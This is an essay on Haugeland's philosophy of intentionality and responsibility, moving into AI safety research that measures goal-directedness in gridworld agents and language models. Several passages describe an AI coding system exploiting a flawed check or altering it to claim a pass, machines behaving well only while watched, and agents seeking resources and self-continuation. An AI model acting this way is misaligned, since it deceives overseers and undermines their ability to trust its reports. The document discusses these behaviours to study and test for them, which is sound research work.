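As *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains, Haugeland holds that mundane findings never conflict by themselves. "There is a bishop on c5" and "there is a bishop on d6" are compatible until someone adds that Black's original bishops can't share a colour. The standards therefore create what he calls an excluded zone, which contains arrangements that a player could recognise but that the standards rule out.

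Two bishops can occupy 2,016 different pairs of squares. While Black has all eight pawns, at most 1,024 of these are legal, because one bishop must be on one of the 32 light squares and the other on one of the 32 dark squares. The other 992 make up the excluded zone in this example. The rule lets the woman catch a mistake of one square sideways, which puts a bishop on the wrong colour of square, but not a mistake of one square diagonally. To catch that, she has to rely on something else, such as the written record and the assumption that pieces stay where players put them.

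The rule helps the player detect errors only if she insists on it. If she dropped it whenever something seemed to break it, two bishops on dark squares would be a surprise but not a sign of error. Haugeland says that testing is a farce if people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble. But she also can't explain away exceptions forever. Commitment to the standards means trying to find and fix what went wrong, and giving up the game if that persistently fails.

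### A deer that becomes a cow

Haugeland uses games to explain how anyone can be wrong about an object. Suppose a hunter sees a deer across a field, walks closer and finds a cow. The two sightings don't conflict by themselves. Perhaps the deer turned into a cow, or perhaps he uses "deer" for anything that is either a deer or a distant cow. The same problem came up with the coin machine.

The hunter rejects both suggestions because he is committed to the principle that deer do not turn into cows. Every close look reveals a cow, and together these findings count against his distant look, or "gang up" on it, as Haugeland says. The hunter was therefore wrong about that animal, and he didn't need anyone else to contradict him.

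The philosopher Josefa Toribio modifies Haugeland's account by distinguishing three ways a system can go wrong. It may malfunction, as a chess computer does when a component burns out. It may also misrepresent something while working properly, without being responsible for the error. Toribio calls this mindless misrepresentation. For example, a chess computer with a camera might mistake a bishop for a pawn in bad light. She reserves "cognitive error" for mistakes that a system can be held responsible for. The second category is useful because it lets us say that the computer misidentified the bishop without crediting it with everything Haugeland requires of a thinker.

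### Ersatz and authentic intentionality

Haugeland's *Authentic intentionality* (2002) applies the account to the view that thinking is a form of computation. Thinking presupposes intentionality, so if thinking is computation, computation must presuppose it too. Haugeland then asks what a system needs in order to have intentionality.

According to a review of the book in which the essay appeared, *Computationalism* (2011), Haugeland classifies intentionality in two independent ways. The first is the familiar distinction between original and derivative intentionality. The second distinguishes genuine intentionality, which may be ordinary or authentic, from the mere appearance of it, which he calls "ersatz".

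| Kind | What it requires | Who or what has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ersatz | Behaviour that makes sense from the intentional stance | Robots and non-human animals |
| Ordinary | Caring whether one's findings fit the standards | People working within standards they accept |
| Authentic | Being ready to give up the standards themselves | People who face up to the failure of those standards |

The chess computer's desire to win is ersatz. We can predict the machine's moves by attributing that desire to it, but in Haugeland's view the machine doesn't want anything. The meaning of a printed sentence is derivative rather than ersatz, because people who can really think gave the sentence that meaning.

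Haugeland argues for this by asking what scientists must do to have knowledge, and describes three levels of self-criticism. The phlogiston theory can illustrate them. It held that a metal loses phlogiston when it burns, yet many metals weigh more afterwards. A chemist who gets this result can first check whether he weighed the metal correctly. If he did, he can ask whether the accepted procedure is sound, and perhaps repeat the experiment in a sealed vessel. If he still gets the result after every improvement, he has to consider whether the theory is wrong. Some chemists avoided this step by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight.

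Haugeland described the corresponding attitudes in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He used "ordinary responsibility" to mean "giving a damn" about whether theory and observation agree. It drives most research and usually succeeds. When it fails even after great effort, a scientist needs a deeper kind of responsibility, which means facing the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland thought that science earns its credibility by taking this risk, and that astrology doesn't take it.

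### Why computers don't give a damn

The phrase comes from Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", where he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Researchers were then trying to make computers understand English by giving them facts and rules for using those facts. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, Haugeland regarded the difficulties they met as a good test of both a machine's general intelligence and its command of language.

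One difficulty was working out which facts were relevant. Haugeland liked an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, "The box was in the pen." People know that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so they think of a playpen. But if the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm," the box may be tiny. A program couldn't search through every combination of its facts about boxes and pens, because there would be far too many.

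Today's language models handle sentences like this easily. If Haugeland had only been predicting that computers would fail at them, he would have been wrong. In *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*, 2025), Joseph Lemelin argues that Haugeland's point applies even more strongly to systems that succeed.

Lemelin explains that the 1979 essay describes four ways in which understanding one thing depends on understanding a larger whole. For the first, Haugeland asks how one could show that an unfamiliar machine is playing chess. One has to identify its inputs and outputs, give a consistent way to translate them into moves, and invite a sceptic to play against it. Each move makes sense only in light of earlier ones, so the sceptic has to judge the game as a whole. The second is that understanding a conversation depends on common sense, any part of which may be needed at any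 point, and the third is that it depends on the speakers' particular situation.

The fourth is what Haugeland calls existential holism. He ends the essay by arguing that only a being that cares who it is can care about guilt, self-respect or death, and that only such a being can read. Readers understand a story about a man who betrays his brother because they could betray someone themselves and have to live with it.

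Lemelin distinguishes additive accounts of understanding from transformative ones. On an additive account, engineers could give a model understanding by making it larger, connecting more modules or getting it to pass harder tests. Some critics of AI share this assumption when they say that a machine lacks one special ingredient and leave the rest of the machine unchanged. Lemelin thinks Haugeland should have said clearly that caring is not a fourth item to add to the other three. In a being that cares, even following a chess game or using common sense is a different kind of activity. Caring also involves time, because such a being's past and future matter to it. On this view, language models do not understand what they write.

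On this reading, the success of language models doesn't refute Haugeland's claim, but the claim becomes harder to test. If caring transforms every ability, we might expect it to change at least some of what a system does. If it changes nothing observable, a critic can fairly ask how Haugeland knows that other people care.

### Who recognises the pattern?

Haugeland's "Pattern and Being" (1993) responds to Dennett's claim that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data. Dennett also treats a pattern as something that somebody could recognise. Haugeland asks who does the recognising, and what standard determines whether they are correct. If an observer has no standard beyond her own tendency to call something a pattern, she can't be mistaken about it.

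In Haugeland's view, she needs to be committed to standards that the objects have to meet. *Reading for Feburary*, an online discussion of the essay, explains that when something she perceives seems to break those standards, either she has misperceived it or she has misunderstood the domain. These are two of the possibilities when she sees both bishops on dark squares.

Haugeland thinks rationality is the standard for beliefs and desires. Anyone who interprets a person as having contradictory beliefs has to look for an explanation and, if there is none, stop attributing beliefs. For him, "adopting a stance is taking a stand". Dennett's Jones, by contrast, may write off a failed prediction about Ella as noise. Haugeland would say that an interpreter who can dismiss any failure like this isn't holding Ella's supposed beliefs to any standard.

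Dennett can reply that calling something noise has a drawback, because every exception makes the description longer. This reply works for coloured dots, which anyone can count. It is less clear what the data are in Ella's case, because somebody has to recognise certain sounds and movements as ordering a steak before a prediction about her order can fail. Haugeland seems right that this recognition needs a standard too.

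But Haugeland's insistence on rationality, read strictly, implies that nobody with inconsistent beliefs could have beliefs at all. As *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* points out, almost everyone has some inconsistent beliefs. The boy at the lemonade stand would stop being a believer when he got his sums wrong. Requiring believers to be only mostly rational avoids this result and brings Haugeland closer to Dennett.

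This argument is about the interpreter's commitment, not that of the system she interprets. Someone could accept that the chess computer's opponent needs standards to be right or wrong about what the computer wants, and still agree with Dennett that the computer wants to win. Haugeland needs the later argument about responsibility to show that the computer's desire is ersatz.

### When everyone agrees

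Haugeland argues against Brandom that social agreement alone can't make thoughts answerable to objects. He calls greetings and similar customs "instituted" because a whole community can't be wrong about how to greet its visitors. But a whole community can be wrong about deer or burning metals, just as the villagers with the hut can all be wrong about whether the roof will hold, though not about whether a leaf entitles someone to enter.

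The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also doubted that Brandom could derive objectivity from social practices. Brandom called the doubt understandable in his published reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. His answer relies on the separate scores that speakers keep for one another, which let people agree that a roof is sound and still understand that they may all be mistaken.

Brandom can also use incompatibility to reply to Haugeland. "That animal is a deer" and "that animal is a cow" are incompatible commitments, so the hunter can't be entitled to both. He makes each claim in response to the animal, so what he may claim depends partly on what is in the field. This gives Brandom most of what Haugeland wanted from constitutive standards.

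Haugeland and Brandom still differ over what people do about a conflict. Suppose the villagers restore consistency by ruling that the hunter's closer look doesn't count. Their scores would then agree, but they would have learned nothing about the animal. Haugeland can say they have failed to take responsibility for getting it right. Brandom can say their ruling was incorrect, but only as another scorekeeper with his own view of what counts as good evidence. That may be all anyone can do, since Haugeland also has to use his own judgement to decide when people have given up too easily.

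The two demands are compatible. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* draws on Haugeland in its account of rule-following and maintains that rules have a social dimension. A player can learn the standards of chess from other people and still care, when she is alone, whether the bishops are where they should be.

### Cats that turn out to be robots

In *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, the philosopher Henry Jackman says he thinks Haugeland makes objects answerable to standards without making the standards answerable to anything. On Haugeland's account, a standard can prove unworkable but not false. Jackman compares this with Henri Poincaré's view that the axioms of geometry define words such as "line". If Jackman is right, people can change their standards but can't discover that they had them wrong.

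Jackman uses an example from Hilary Putnam. We take it for granted that cats are animals, but suppose we found out that everything we had ever called a cat was a robot. Most people would say that cats had turned out to be robots. Haugeland's view implies instead that there had never been any cats. The same reasoning gives a sensible result for phlogiston, which chemists did conclude never existed. An adequate account has to explain why the two cases seem different, and Haugeland's appears to treat them alike.

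The same problem can arise in chess. Suppose a beginner who has never heard of pawn promotion sees two black bishops on dark squares when one black pawn is missing. She thinks the position is impossible, but she is wrong about chess, and she is still playing the same game after she learns the promotion rule. Jackman argues that scientists too are trying to find out the rules of a game that is already going on, although they have no rulebook to consult as she does.

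Haugeland allows people to revise their standards, but he says that doing so changes the game. Jackman compares Haugeland's view to a ship whose core planks nobody can replace, so that if it keeps leaking, the crew has to abandon it for another ship. Jackman would let the crew replace any plank, including the most basic ones. His version seems better, and it keeps most of Haugeland's account. The woman can insist on the rule about bishops strongly enough to catch her own mistakes while accepting that she may have learned it wrong.

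### Could a machine take responsibility?

The reviewer of *Computationalism* likes Haugeland's three levels of criticism but has two objections to the conclusions he draws from them. One is that science may not be typical of knowledge. The immune system contains antibodies and memory cells that match past infections, and this match is not accidental, even though nobody acquired it through scientific investigation. Haugeland could reply that an antibody can fit the wrong molecule without being mistaken about it, much as the coin machine accepts a slug. Toribio's notion of mindless misrepresentation would cover such cases.

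The other objection is harder to answer. Human scientists take responsibility for criticising their own work, but that doesn't prove that nobody could program a machine to do the same. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that he was "quite confident" computational machines could not take responsibility. He argued that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer can't refuse to execute its highest-priority program. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to suppose that someone who refuses an order out of conscience is merely following a higher-priority rule.

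This argument conflicts with what Haugeland says about Searle in the same interview. He replies that the man in the Chinese room plays the part of the processor, and that nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese. The question was whether the whole system could. By the same reasoning, the fact that a processor can't refuse an instruction doesn't show that the whole system can't refuse a request. Nerve cells always follow the laws of chemistry, and Haugeland didn't conclude from this that people can't refuse requests.

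In his 2010 paper "How 'Authentic Intentionality' Can Be Enabled", Matteo Colombo suggests that the standards may reflect statistical regularities in the environments where the brain's sensory systems evolved and develop. A brain shaped by a world in which solid things don't vanish would then treat an apparent disappearance as a probable error. Colombo anticipates the objection that a built-in expectation is not a commitment, and responds by appealing to self-conscious uses of representation. His proposal shows how neural computation might make commitment possible, but it does less to explain what turns an expectation into something a person takes responsibility for.

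Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) suggests that people might breed responsible machines as farmers breed animals, by repeatedly selecting the best behaved. The essay admits that when a driverless car brakes for an obstacle, its apparent responsibility may be a useful illusion. Breeders can select only for what they observe, so this method might produce machines that behave responsibly only while people are checking. But that doesn't rule out producing machines that really are responsible. Evolution selected humans for surviving and having children, yet some of them came to care about scientific questions, such as whether phlogiston exists.

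### People who would fail

Many people never question the basic standards they live by, and some defend them against any evidence. If thinking required authentic responsibility from everyone, these people would have no thoughts. Haugeland avoids this conclusion by saying that such responsibility has to exist "at least sometimes and in some people". Someone with only ordinary responsibility can then have genuine thoughts within a practice that other people are prepared to criticise.

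If a chemist can rely on colleagues to question the theory, an AI system working beside them might be able to as well, which makes it harder to exclude machines. Haugeland could answer that the chemist at least cares whether his own results fit the theory. But a man too depressed to care whether he is right about anything can still believe that it is raining. Haugeland would probably say that the man retains the capacity to care even if he isn't using it. We would then need a way to tell an unused capacity from an absent one, in both people and machines.

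The account also treats a dog's desire for its dinner as ersatz. As with Brandom's account, this claim is easier to accept if it means only that the dog lacks a kind of thought that people have. Haugeland's argument from scientific practice gives little reason to believe anything stronger.

### What to look for in an AI system

Haugeland doubted that any computer could have this kind of commitment, but his account suggests what to look for. The engineer can test whether the AI system that writes programs is committed to the standards of programming, or just produces whatever the automatic check accepts, by arranging situations in which a program cannot both meet those standards and pass the check.

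| Situation | Response that counts against commitment | Response that counts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The check reports twelve passes from ten tests | The system announces success | It looks for the cause, including a mistake of its own |
| A user tells it to ignore the discrepancy | It starts describing the result as sound | It may move on, but still says that the result can't be right |
| Its usual way of finding faults gives contradictory answers | It keeps using the method and picks the convenient answer | It repairs the method and rechecks earlier results |
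| No program could meet the specification | It alters the check or claims a pass | It rules out other explanations, then says the task must change |

The first two rows test whether the system insists on a standard, and the third and fourth correspond to the higher levels of self-criticism. A system could also fail by giving up the standard too easily. If it blamed the specification every time a program crashed, it would be like a chess player who declared a new variant whenever she lost a piece.

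One good response would be weak evidence, because the system's makers may have trained it to report this kind of discrepancy. The engineer would learn more by testing the system in an unfamiliar domain. She could invent a board game, let the system play until it had mastered the rules, and then show it a position that the rules make impossible. She could also discourage it from raising the problem, for example by letting it finish sooner if it said nothing. If it still objected across many such games, its objections would be hard to explain as a habit learned for one kind of error.

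Someone who agrees with Haugeland about machines could call even this only a good imitation of caring. But mathematicians were also trained as children to check their sums, and we don't conclude that one who finds an error in her own proof is imitating concern for the truth. A critic who accepts such behaviour as evidence that she cares needs a reason to give it no weight in the machine's case.

The engineer might not welcome a system that met Haugeland's full standard. He describes responsibility as the ability to distinguish what one is told to do from what one ought to do. A system with that ability would treat a false pass as its own failure, as she hoped, but it might also decide that the program she asked for shouldn't be written.

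## A mouse looking for cheese: how AI safety research measures goals

Since 2018, AI safety researchers have turned Dennett's criterion into formulas that a computer can evaluate. Several of them explain their formulas with a mouse in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares. A program plays the mouse, moving one square at a time, and a marked square is the cheese. If the mouse keeps reaching the cheese, "it wants the cheese" seems a good description, but a formula has to include a measure of how good it is and a set of alternative descriptions.

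### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of description, based on Dennett's physical and intentional stances. A device description lists responses, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best steps towards it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's numerical settings. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

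They choose between the descriptions with Bayes' rule, which tells an observer how far to shift her confidence between rival hypotheses. If she starts out equally confident in both, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a mouse takes ten steps along a corridor, all towards the cheese. The agent model gives each of these steps a probability of 0.9, to allow for slips, and the device model gives each 0.5, as if the mouse were tossing a coin. The probability of all ten steps is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, under the agent model and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the device model. The observer should then be about 99.7% confident that the mouse is an agent. If one of the ten steps had gone the wrong way, she should still be about 97.5% confident.

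But suppose the cheese was at the right-hand end of the corridor the whole time. A second device model, "always go right", also gives each step a probability of 0.9 if it makes the same allowance for slips. It predicts the ten steps as well as the agent model does, so which model the observer favours now depends on how confident she was in each at the start (her priors).

| Starting confidence: agent / coin / always right | After ten steps: agent / coin / always right |
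|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 49.9% / 0.1% / 49.9% |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 66.6% / 0.1% / 33.3% |
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 18.1% / 0.2% / 81.6% |

A thousand more steps to the right would eliminate the coin but leave the other two hypotheses in the same proportion.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions a higher starting probability, halving it for every extra bit. The difficulty is that a device description can include a program that works out what an agent would do, so any agent can also count as a device if a fixed length is added to the description. They consider also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

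They tested the method on a yellow triangle that an experimenter could steer among walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was unlikely to be an accident. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds favoured the device description. On one path, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, and it counted as an agent only if the agent model allowed for a change of goal.

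Since the experimenter could choose every move, the method can show that a path looks like the pursuit of a goal, but not whether the goal belongs to the triangle or to the person steering it. Orseau and colleagues also call their probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's priors and on the models she considers. Dennett would add that once she has chosen these, how well each model predicts the path does not depend on her.

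### Moving the cheese

The simplest way to find out whether the mouse wants cheese or always goes right is to put the cheese on the left. The agent model gives a step to the left a probability of 0.9, and the "always go right" model gives it 0.1. Each step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the agent model by nine, so two steps multiply them by 81.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of experiment part of the definition of an agent. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. The idea that agents are moved by reasons comes from Dennett, but the test is causal. A rock that blocks a pipe fails it because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, although someone who looked only at the result might say that the rock wanted to stop the water.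 A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They criticise the comparison of agents with devices because it is based only on what a system actually does, which could let the rock count as an agent. They also point out that when a system makes a single choice between two actions, the description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

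In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter can change how slippery the ice is, where the cheese is likely to be, or both, and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. The table gives the best choice for a mouse that wants cheese and for one that only wants to be on the right-hand square.

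| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Wants the cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Always chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | Right | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | Left | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | Left | Right |

All three mice behave alike in the first row. Their behavior in the other rows distinguishes the two agents from the device, and the agents' goals from each other. However, the mouse has to be able to learn about each change. If someone secretly moves the cheese for a single trial and the mouse goes to the usual place, it may still want the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use the results of such experiments to work out, under certain assumptions, which variables are an agent's decisions and which are the outcomes it is trying to bring about.

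The definition is stricter about thermostats than Dennett's. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of most game-playing programs that stop learning after training. Kenton and colleagues regard the training process as the agent, and say that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

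This fits the coin machine in Panama, where the franchise holder's choice settled what the device was for. It is less helpful for a program that has stopped learning but still does damage. Language-model agents are also harder to classify than thermostats. Their numerical settings may stay fixed, but a user can tell one that a command that used to save files now deletes them, and see whether it stops using the command. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI agents under the name "functional agency", and says the AI field generally sets looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

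### Ninety per cent of the time

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's criterion to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors. The cheese is behind each door equally often, and the mouse can smell where it is. The mouse picks the right door 90% of the time. Someone who treats the doors as equally likely needs one bit to record each choice. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese and succeeds 90% of the time needs only 0.47 bits on average, the same as for each dot in the picture with 10% errors. Assuming the goal therefore saves about 0.53 bits per choice. It would save nothing if the mouse picked the right door half the time, and a full bit if it always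 did. In the paper's example, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.28 bits.

The measure needs to say what a less than perfect cheese-seeker would do. For each level of success, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as not to assume anything more about the mouse. For a single choice, the model gives each action a probability proportional to

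exp(β × utility)

Here utility is how well the action achieves the goal, and β is how strongly the goal influences the choice. If β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it takes the best action more often. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the mouse's actions. If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, a success rate of 90% gives a β of about 1.1.

More options allow a higher score. With four doors, random guessing incurs a loss of two bits, and a mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time scores about 1.37. But β can be negative, so with two doors, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases.

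The researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The program has to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then had the program play perfectly but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When a computer searched for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if it wanted only those.

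The measure compares a goal only with random guessing, so it can give a misleading score to the mouse that always goes right. That mouse scores a full bit if the cheese is always on the right and zero if the cheese is on either side equally often.

The AI system that writes programs raises a similar problem. Suppose it completes 100 tasks, and in five of them the automatic check has a flaw that lets a broken program through. The system exploits the flaw in all five and submits a working program in the other 95. If each task is treated as a choice between two programs, "it wants an accepted program" scores a full bit per task, but "it wants a working program" still scores 0.71 bits. An engineer who tested only the second description might take that score as good evidence that the system wants working programs.

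### Goals that fit any behaviour

If researchers may choose any goal, they can always find one that fits. MacDermott and colleagues note that a deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, since one can say that it wants to do exactly what it does. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They instead measure goals about something else, such as where the mouse ends up.

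McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, but not what the system is for. The theorist may attribute to it any goal and any beliefs about its environment that would together make its behaviour the best possible. The beliefs need not be true. Every system has at least one such interpretation. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, it also has an interpretation on which any other behaviour would be worse. The theorist only has to say that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it does anything different.

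Dennett's lectern is a system of this kind, since it supposedly wants to stay where it is. McGregor and colleagues see the result as a challenge to any attempt to recognise agents by their behaviour, including the 2018 comparison of agents with devices. Penalising contrived goals can meet the challenge, and the 2018 comparison does this by assigning longer descriptions a lower prior probability. McGregor and colleagues' own framework has no such penalty. They say it lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others, and that it can't rank one attribution above another.

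Beliefs and goals depend closely on each other. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has succeeded and is now in room X, where the left button would bring a second success. Otherwise it is in room Y, where it has not yet succeeded and only the right button works. It should press the right button, because a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who didn't know that the system needed only one success might conclude that it believed it was in room Y.

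Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the mouse to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go to the cheese if it could eat it only later. They then add a second mouse, which sees the first walk away from the cheese and has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To decide, it has to work out what the first mouse expects it to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. The paper concludes that a measurement describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it, not a property of the system.

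The second mouse is a serious practical problem, especially for anyone studying AI agents that work in groups. The conclusion about objectivity is less convincing. How well a key fits a lock is also a relation between two things, but it isn't a matter of opinion. An experimenter could also answer many of the questions about cheese, for instance by swapping in a different kind. Where no experiment could distinguish two descriptions, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which is correct.

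### Language models that stack blocks

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't want it or because it has a poor sense of smell. The measures so far mostly treat these cases alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

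goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm if it used all its skill, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. It scores 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A less skilled model that could average only 16 cm, and does so, scores 1. (These heights are invented for illustration.)

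The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of sixteen by about 0.2 cm. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully during the larger task.

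They used four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. With five blocks there are fifteen ways to do it.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the best division and build it, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
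- **Combined task:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The GPT-4 models could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

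The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly general property of a model. Instructions to "really go for it" improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, but it still did worse than its measured abilities allowed.

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If the model holds back there too, the method underestimates its ability and scores it too high on the larger task. Everitt and colleagues also measure only the goal in the instructions. Companies may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block once might be pursuing brevity effectively. A low score would then reflect competition from another goal rather than a lack of goals. All eight models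 are now old, so the method matters more than the scores.

### A key with no door

A mouse can also go the wrong way because it is mistaken about where the cheese is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, look for such mistakes inside a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made the best move 97% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79% of the time on grids fifteen wide. Turning or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction.

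A useless key could distract the model. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions.

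They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing the text. The reconstructions put the goal and the model's own position roughly in the right place but were inaccurate about the walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid.

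Some wrong moves would fit a faulty map by chance, especially on open grids, where two directions are often equally good. The figure was 88% on fairly open grids but only 37% in mazes, where a match is stronger evidence. The experimenters also tried altering the model's internal activity to make it behave as if the goal or its own position had moved. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, so they leave open whether the model uses the map they found.

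Unlike Dennett, Arghal and colleagues hold that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether a system is goal-directed. Dennett could accept their results as evidence of how a pattern in behaviour comes about and still deny that a goal must have a particular form inside the machine. Rajcic and Søgaard give a reason to agree with him. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and a program that examined the networks' numerical settings did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This result casts doubt on one method, but it doesn't rule out finding a large model's goals by looking inside it.

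Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, stay closer to Dennett and test the other half of the stance, the attribution of beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and experiments in social science. They asked sixteen questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds. They estimated a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest.

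For the most capable models, the predictions usually ranked a case in which the model acted above one in which it didn't more than 90% of the time. They stayed accurate for areas and kinds of instructions that the researchers had not used to fit them. Weaker models were much less predictable. On Dennett's criterion, this is good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about these subjects. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because the instructions often told the model what to aim for.

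### Predicting what nobody has tested

Defining goals by prediction is useful to safety researchers because they want to know what a system will do in situations too dangerous or too numerous to test. A correctly attributed goal lets them predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones. A mouse that wants cheese will probably look for a way round a new wall, and an observer can predict this without knowing anything about its program. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues cite the worry that agents with very different aims might all try to acquire resources and keep themselves running, because both help with almost any goal.

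The definition also suits the harms people fear. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues, something without beliefs can't really mislead anyone, so the case for worrying about deceptive AI already relies on the intentional stance. The paper also warns that a language model's beliefs change easily with its context, and that the model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. A belief that predicts the model's answers in one conversation may therefore fail to predict them in the next.

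Researchers can also look for early evidence of long-term goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. Someone worried about a system's plans for next year can therefore look for signs in its effects on the world tomorrow.

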